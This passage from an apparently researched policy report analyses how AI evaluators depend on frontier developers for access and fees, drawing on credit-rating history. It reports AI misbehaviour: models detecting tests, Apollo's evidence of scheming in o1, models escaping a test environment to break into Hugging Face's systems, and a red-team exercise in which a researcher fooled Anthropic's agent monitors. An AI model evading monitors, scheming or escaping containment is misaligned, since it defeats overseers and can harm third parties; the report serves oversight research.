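All 19 partnerships included OpenAI or Anthropic. If each joint assessment is divided equally among the companies in it, OpenAI accounts for 54% of the partnerships and Anthropic for 43%. The sum of squared shares, used earlier to measure client concentration, is 0.48, close to the 0.5 for an evaluator with two equal clients.

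This measure is rough because it counts assessments, not the time they took. METR also does research that needs no developer's consent, such as a survey of 349 technical workers about how AI affects their productivity. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR would lose about half of its partnership work but much less than half of its total work.

METR's three assessments without company involvement covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Anyone can download these models, so METR could test them without permission. It couldn't do the same with a model that exists only on a developer's own computers.

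### Access has only one supplier

An evaluator that loses a client can look for another, and one that loses its free tokens can buy more if it has the money. But only OpenAI can give an evaluator access to an unreleased OpenAI model, so more donations would not make up for losing that access.

Evaluators usually get less access than they want. According to Brundage and colleagues, most can only send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely see its training data or its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Without the chain of thought, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected the test.

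Developers have kept control over who tests their models and when. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to working with third parties "when available and feasible". These phrases let a developer decide that a particular evaluation isn't appropriate or feasible.

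METR's relations with developers were once even less formal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an early statement in which METR described its tests as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or commitments about access. By 2026 METR was using lawyers to negotiate agreements with developers. A written agreement can protect an evaluator during a project, but it doesn't oblige the developer to sign another one for the next model.

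### How a developer can apply pressure without paying

Brundage and colleagues report that the contracts setting an evaluator's access and right to publish are nearly always confidential. They reason that evaluators who need access to future models may feel pressure to soften their conclusions or withhold some findings, but they don't measure how often this happens.

A developer can also weaken an evaluation without asking anyone to change a conclusion, most simply by allowing less time. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days.

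Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 trials. An evaluator with time for 2,000 trials has a 98% chance of seeing this at least once. If the developer allows only a tenth of the time, the evaluator can run 200 trials, and the chance falls to

1 − (499/500)^200 = 0.33.

In two cases out of three, the evaluator would then honestly report finding no dangerous behaviour. A careful reader might notice the small number of trials, but a headline or system card could easily leave it out.

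Pressure from developers is hard to detect because delays and poor access don't prove bad intent. Brundage and colleagues list faulty interfaces, tight limits on use, and models that change halfway through a test, all of which can happen by accident. When a banker told Moody's that he would take a deal elsewhere, the analysts knew he was pressuring them. But an evaluator that gets five days with a new model can't be sure whether the developer is punishing it for its last report or rushing to launch.

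METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and that they use codenames for it. Developers need this confidentiality to protect their trade secrets, but it also means that if a developer ended a project early, the public might never learn that it had begun.

A developer's withdrawal matters most when an evaluator compares several companies. In a hypothetical exercise, five developers let an evaluator check how often their safeguards catch a misbehaving AI agent. The results are 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40%, an average of 74%. If the fifth developer sees its result and withdraws, and the evaluator has agreed not to name it, the published average is 82.5%. The report is accurate but makes the industry look safer than it is. Rating shopping misled investors in a similar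 way.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examines the risk of losing control of models made by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It covers February and March of that year. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR and helped to structure the project and negotiate the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026). The project is the only one of METR's listed partnerships that includes Google or Meta.

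METR depended on these companies for information as well as models. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the companies told it how they monitored their systems and what misleading reasoning they had observed. An evaluator that receives such information in writing can look for contradictions and ask further questions, but it can't easily discover a problem that the company hasn't noticed or has left out. A credit analyst who relied on an issuer's loan files had much the same difficulty.

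At Anthropic, METR could check more for itself. One of its researchers spent three weeks working inside the company, testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

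However, METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did, because developers can often read what a model writes while it reasons. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered those notes too.

Anthropic had more of its weaknesses exposed because it gave METR access. Charnock and colleagues call METR's assessment the first of its kind at any frontier developer, so METR had no comparable findings about the other three companies. A reader who counted the published vulnerabilities would conclude that Anthropic was the least safe of the four, though its monitors may have been no worse than the others'. If developers expect the public to read reports this way, they have a reason to give evaluators as little access as they can.

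### Critics and critical findings

Some critics think that independence wouldn't solve the main problem. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because they let developers carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. It also notes that the AI Security Institute doesn't regard its evaluations as comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. On this view, even an evaluator that took nothing from developers could do harm, since people may treat a tested model as safe.

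METR describes its role as providing early warnings and ways to check what developers are doing to reduce risk. This answers the criticism that it certifies models as safe, but its warnings help only if a developer or government acts on them.

Evaluators also disagree about how they should be funded. METR calls independent funding crucial to its work and part of how it keeps its research accurate. Apollo thinks evaluators should be paid a fair price until the field is mature enough for other arrangements, and it points to established industries as a model. Both positions have drawbacks, because METR must keep finding donors and Apollo must keep finding customers.

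Both organisations have published findings that a developer might have preferred to keep quiet. Apollo tested o1 in partnership with OpenAI before the model's release in 2024, and published what it describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, or secretly pursue aims of their own. Apollo says it later worked with OpenAI on ways to reduce scheming, so the publicity evidently didn't end the relationship.

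In the summer of 2026, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR published these limits along with its findings, so readers can judge how far to trust the findings.

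Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This amounts to criticism of the kind of testing evaluators have mostly done. It also supports the case for working inside developers' offices, which would bring more work to evaluators such as Apollo, so Apollo isn't a neutral judge.

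These publications are evidence that evaluators don't simply tell developers what they want to hear. But a developer often benefits from learning about a weakness in its monitors, just as a company benefits from hiring someone to test its computer security. OpenAI also had to explain the Hugging Face attack to the public, and an outside investigation could make its account more believable. An issuer, by contrast, gained nothing from a low rating. An evaluator would better demonstrate its independence by reporting a finding that made a developer cancel a launch or lose a large contract, while still needing that developer's permission to examine its next model.

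## What the rating evidence implies for AI evaluators, and ways to reduce dependence

AI evaluators differ from rating agencies in too many ways for us to estimate their bias from the size of any favour that large issuers got in ratings. But both can depend on a few clients who want good results, and an evaluator funded by developers' fees depends more on its largest clients than Moody's did. An average top-ten mortgage issuer supplied perhaps 2.6% of Moody's revenue, and there are too few frontier developers for an evaluator to get its largest client's share that low on their fees alone.

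### Why five payers can't meet a 10% cap

If an evaluator's only income is fees from five developers, its largest client supplies at least 20% of its revenue. Each supplies exactly 20% if all five pay the same, and unequal fees make the largest share higher. That minimum is twice the level at which the SEC bars a rating agency from rating a client. To get every share down to 10%, the evaluator would need ten clients that pay equally.

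There may never be enough frontier developers to keep each one's fees within 10% of an evaluator's revenue, so the evaluator would need income from other sources. If the largest developer pays a fraction m of all developer fees, and those fees make up a fraction f of the evaluator's revenue, that developer's share of the revenue is m × f. Under a 10% cap, f can't exceed 0.10 / m.

| Largest developer's fraction of all developer fees | Most that developers together could supply under a 10% cap | Under a 15% cap |
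|---|---|---|
| 20% (five equal payers) | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 25% | 38% |
| 54% | 19% | 28% |

The last row uses OpenAI's share of METR's company partnerships. METR charges no fees, but an evaluator whose fees were split the same way would need more than 80% of its revenue from donors, governments or other customers to meet the stricter cap.

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client, but they suspect that a limit of 10% or 15% may be too low for frontier AI because the field has so few companies. They note that a firm could stay below the limit more easily by also auditing smaller AI companies or doing other work. The other work helps only if it is for other customers, because selling advice to the same developer would raise that developer's share.

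More thorough audits increase client concentration because they cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, one that relies less on the company's own statements costs $1 million or more, and continuous checking costs several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would exceed a 10% cap on revenue from one client at any evaluator with revenue below $10 million. An evaluator paid $4 million a year for continuous checking would need at least $40 million in revenue to stay within the cap.

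A large firm can absorb such fees easily. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each of them expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year. Accenture would need revenue of just over $2 billion to stay under a 10% cap, and its revenue is far higher. But Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic could account for a much larger share of Faculty's revenue than of Accenture's, just as Enron accounted for a much larger share of revenue at Andersen's Houston office than at Andersen as a whole.

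### What the theory predicts, and what a favour would look like

The simple condition from the theory section can also be applied to AI evaluators, again assuming a 50% chance that the client leaves after a refusal and a 60% loss of business after exposure. An evaluator that gets 20% of its revenue from one developer then loses an average of 10% of its revenue by refusing that developer a favour. It loses less by agreeing unless the favour has more than a 1 in 6 chance of coming to light. For an average top-ten mortgage issuer, that threshold was 1 in 46.

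These numbers could be wrong in either direction. A developer may find it easier to leave than an issuer did, because mortgage investors expected ratings, while a developer can often do without outside testing. But an evaluator has little to sell besides its credibility, and if exposure would put it out of business, the threshold falls from one in six to one in ten. Users may also discover what an evaluator missed within weeks of a model's release, whereas a weak mortgage pool could take years to fail, though this check is missing when a developer uses a model only internally. The condition also counts only money, and people who took up this work because AI worries them may refuse a favour however much money they would lose.

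The same reasoning applies to access when an evaluator takes no fees. The relevant share is then the fraction of its work that needs the developer's permission, which can be much larger than 20%.

A favour to a developer would also be harder to recognise than a favour to an issuer. A favoured issuer got a better grade or a larger AAA share, which outsiders could compare across deals. AI evaluators have no common grade, so a favour would more likely be a narrower test, softer wording or an unpublished result. Suppose a model would switch off its monitoring software in 3 of 200 trials. The evaluator could report that figure, write only that the model rarely interfered with oversight, or agree beforehand to leave monitoring out of the test. All three reports would be accurate, but readers could learn how often the problem occurred only from the first.

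### How to test for bias

No study has yet shown that developers' payments bias AI evaluations. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that evaluators who need continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments, but they don't measure whether evaluators do so. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because evaluators' independence is hard to study. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that questions about independence concern what would have happened under other arrangements, and the data often don't exist.

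A good test would be to give the same model to several evaluators and check whether those that depend more on its developer report fewer problems. Baghai and Becker compared Indian rating agencies in much this way. Suppose Evaluator X gets 40% of its revenue from Developer A and 5% from Developer B, while Evaluator Y gets 5% from A and 40% from B. Both evaluators test the same two models, one from each developer, and measure how often each model carries out harmful requests.

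| Harmful requests carried out | Evaluator X reports | Evaluator Y reports |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 12% | 18% |
| Developer B's model | 20% | 14% |

Each evaluator reports a lower figure for the developer it depends on more. If X were simply more lenient than Y, it would report less for both models, and if A's model were simply safer, both evaluators would report less for it. Neither explanation fits. The estimated effect of dependence is

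[(12 − 18) − (20 − 14)] / [(40 − 5) − (5 − 40)] = −12 / 70 = −0.17.

An extra 10 percentage points of client share would thus go with a reported failure rate 1.7 points lower.

A real study would need many such comparisons, and each evaluator would need the same version of the model, the same access and the same amount of time. Researchers would also need to know what each developer supplied before the test began, including free tokens, valued at their market price. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

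Final reports alone wouldn't be enough, since an evaluator may favour a client by leaving things out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, with the question, model version and methods, and document any later changes. Researchers could compare plans and drafts with the published reports to see which tests were omitted and which conclusions were softened. Readers who didn't know who wrote a report could score its wording.

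Developers shouldn't choose the evaluators for such a study, because they might pick sympathetic ones. Random assignment would prevent that, but Developer A may already have become X's largest client because X honestly takes an optimistic view of A's methods, much as a Spanish bank might prefer an agency that thinks well of Spanish loans. A sudden change in dependence would be more informative. If a large grant halved every developer's share of X's revenue, and X's findings about A then became harsher while Y's didn't, X's honest opinion of A's methods would be unlikely to explain the change. Later incidents, or a much longer test of the same model, could show whose findings had been right.

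Evaluators currently seldom produce comparable results. Many specialise. Apollo Research, for instance, looks for deception, while SecureBio looks for biological risks. Government institutes in an international network have published three joint tests, but Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for example, contributed annotation and later test tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The exercises therefore don't provide a separate finding from each member. Even with better data, researchers could detect only a large bias, because there are only a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen evaluators.

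### Disclosure, fees and longer contracts

Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. Eight groups, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has published its first standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bans payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Its other conditions, according to Adan and colleagues, include enough access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

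Disclosing each client's share of an evaluator's revenue lets readers allow for the evaluator's dependence, though it doesn't reduce it. Readers need the exact percentage, the value of any free tokens, and the fraction of the evaluator's work that requires the developer's consent. Disclosure probably does less for AI than it could for bonds. An investor who distrusted a large issuer's rating could ask for a higher yield, but someone who distrusts an AI evaluation has no similar way to protect themselves from the model.

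Brundage and colleagues consider fees that don't depend on results insufficient, because the evaluator can still hope for another contract. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, such as completing data collection or delivering evidence that others can inspect. They would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, which would give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate.

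A multi-year contract that is expensive to end early makes a developer's threat to leave less credible. With a 5% chance of exposure, cutting the chance of losing the client from 50% to 10% raises the client share at which a rater gives in from 6% to 30%, as in the theory section. An evaluator with five equal clients, at 20% each, should then refuse to give in.

The protection weakens as the contract nears its end. Kalkar and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement at Meta, whose Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. Meta therefore can't dismiss a critic directly, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. A long contract also doesn't guarantee good access unless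 it specifies which models the evaluator may test and how soon.

### Pooled fees and public money

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose and pay the evaluators. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for frontier companies to create an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convening its founding members and supplying the first money. No evaluator would then depend on one developer's fees. But unless the law compels developers to contribute, a developer that dislikes the findings can stop paying, and a fund with five equal contributors would then lose a fifth of its income.

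Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory. A fund administrator would collect fees in advance, and a committee would oversee the choice of evaluators, who would bid by submitting testing plans. The committee would check competence and security before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator wouldn't see the findings and would need to know only that the work was complete.

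This would remove the developer's two main sources of financial influence, its choice of evaluator and its control of the fee. The Gujarat experiment, which combined central payment with random assignment, gives some reason to expect an improvement. As in Gujarat, the fund's managers must not favor a particular result, so Kalkar and colleagues would bar developers and evaluators from managing it.

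Personal ties would remain. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may still want to please it. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in this field that might benefit from a compulsory fund.

Insurers could also fund evaluations, according to Brundage and colleagues. An insurer that covers a developer against harm loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it should want an accurate evaluation. But it would care only about losses it has to pay for, and the losses from a catastrophe could exceed any policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is too little evidence about how the alternatives work.

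Government funding would remove all of developers' influence over an evaluator's income. Thurnherr and colleagues say that evaluations developed by government institutes have the advantages of independence and access to classified information, but they expect the work to be expensive and to do little for outside evaluators. Governments could instead give grants to outside evaluators, but they would have less control over quality. A public evaluator has only one funder, though, and ministers may not want to embarrass a favoured company. Kalkar and colleagues add that funding restrictions and government salary caps could hold back a public body.

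### A right of access and a second opinion

None of these funding arrangements gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model, so the evaluator still depends on the developer for it. Reducing that dependence has to involve limiting the developer's power to refuse. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers obtain data from large online platforms. The researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform may propose an alternative. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration body issue a binding decision in any dispute. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding it.

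Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. They recommend that AI evaluators get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the omissions affected its conclusions.

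A legal right of access would protect evaluators best if it belonged to them. If the law only requires a developer to have some outside evaluation, the developer can still replace a strict evaluator with a friendlier one. Evaluators with their own right of access would still depend on developers for fees, and a developer could comply slowly.

Review by a second evaluator works differently, because it raises the chance that a favour comes to light. Suppose an oversight body picks one in five evaluations at random for review, and a review exposes a favour three times out of four. This adds a 15% chance of exposure to the original 5%, for a combined chance of

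1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.19.

With 60% of its business at risk, agreeing now costs the evaluator 11.6% of revenue on average. Refusing a client that supplies 20% of revenue still costs 10%, so the evaluator should refuse.

The second evaluator also has to be independent of the developer, or both evaluators may settle on the more generous view, as S&P and Moody's often seem to have done with CDOs. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the fund administrator would choose the reviewers and pay them from a reserve that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block. The reviewers would need their own access to repeat the tests, and they would still miss problems if that access were as inadequate as the original evaluator's.

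### Who chooses and pays under the 2026 laws and commitments

Several American states passed laws on AI evaluation in 2026. The strictest that Kalkar and colleagues describe is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. But Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring developers to "annually retain a third party", which leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. The developer would normally pay the auditor too, so the strength of the independence requirement will depend largely on how Illinois interprets financial independence.

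California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply to a state agency for official recognition if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. It doesn't require developers to use recognised evaluators. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues don't mention a pooled fund or assignment of evaluators in either law. Recognition can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of those that qualify. American regulators also recognised the big rating agencies, and issuers still chose among them.

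Companies made voluntary commitments in the same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as self-regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

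| Law or commitment | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 813 | Presumably whoever wants the evaluation, since it is voluntary | Presumably the same party |
| California AB 1405 | Presumably the auditor's client | Presumably the client |
| White House accord | Presumably each company that signed | Presumably the company |
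| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, for now |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR, under the plan reported in September |
| OpenAI's commitment | Presumably OpenAI | Not settled by the promise of access |

The deal between Anthropic and Accenture most closely resembles the issuer-pays arrangement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic will add other evaluators. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic,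 but would also mean it had more developers to please. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that made those customers wary of the technology could cost it more than the evaluation fee.

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for stricter separation between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier companies and to receive no pay that depends on their findings. Those conditions would still allow a developer to choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee.

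Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR receives no fee but still depends on the company for access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and talking to other organisations. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

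Congress is considering rules that would give evaluators a more secure role. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also create licensed evaluators but would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection could remove one of the main deterrents to favouritism, since the studies of American and Chinese auditors suggest that liability makes them stricter with important clients. Small evaluators need some protection, since a developer could ruin one by suing over a critical report. A narrower immunity could cover lawsuits by the developer and still let people harmed by a careless evaluation sue.
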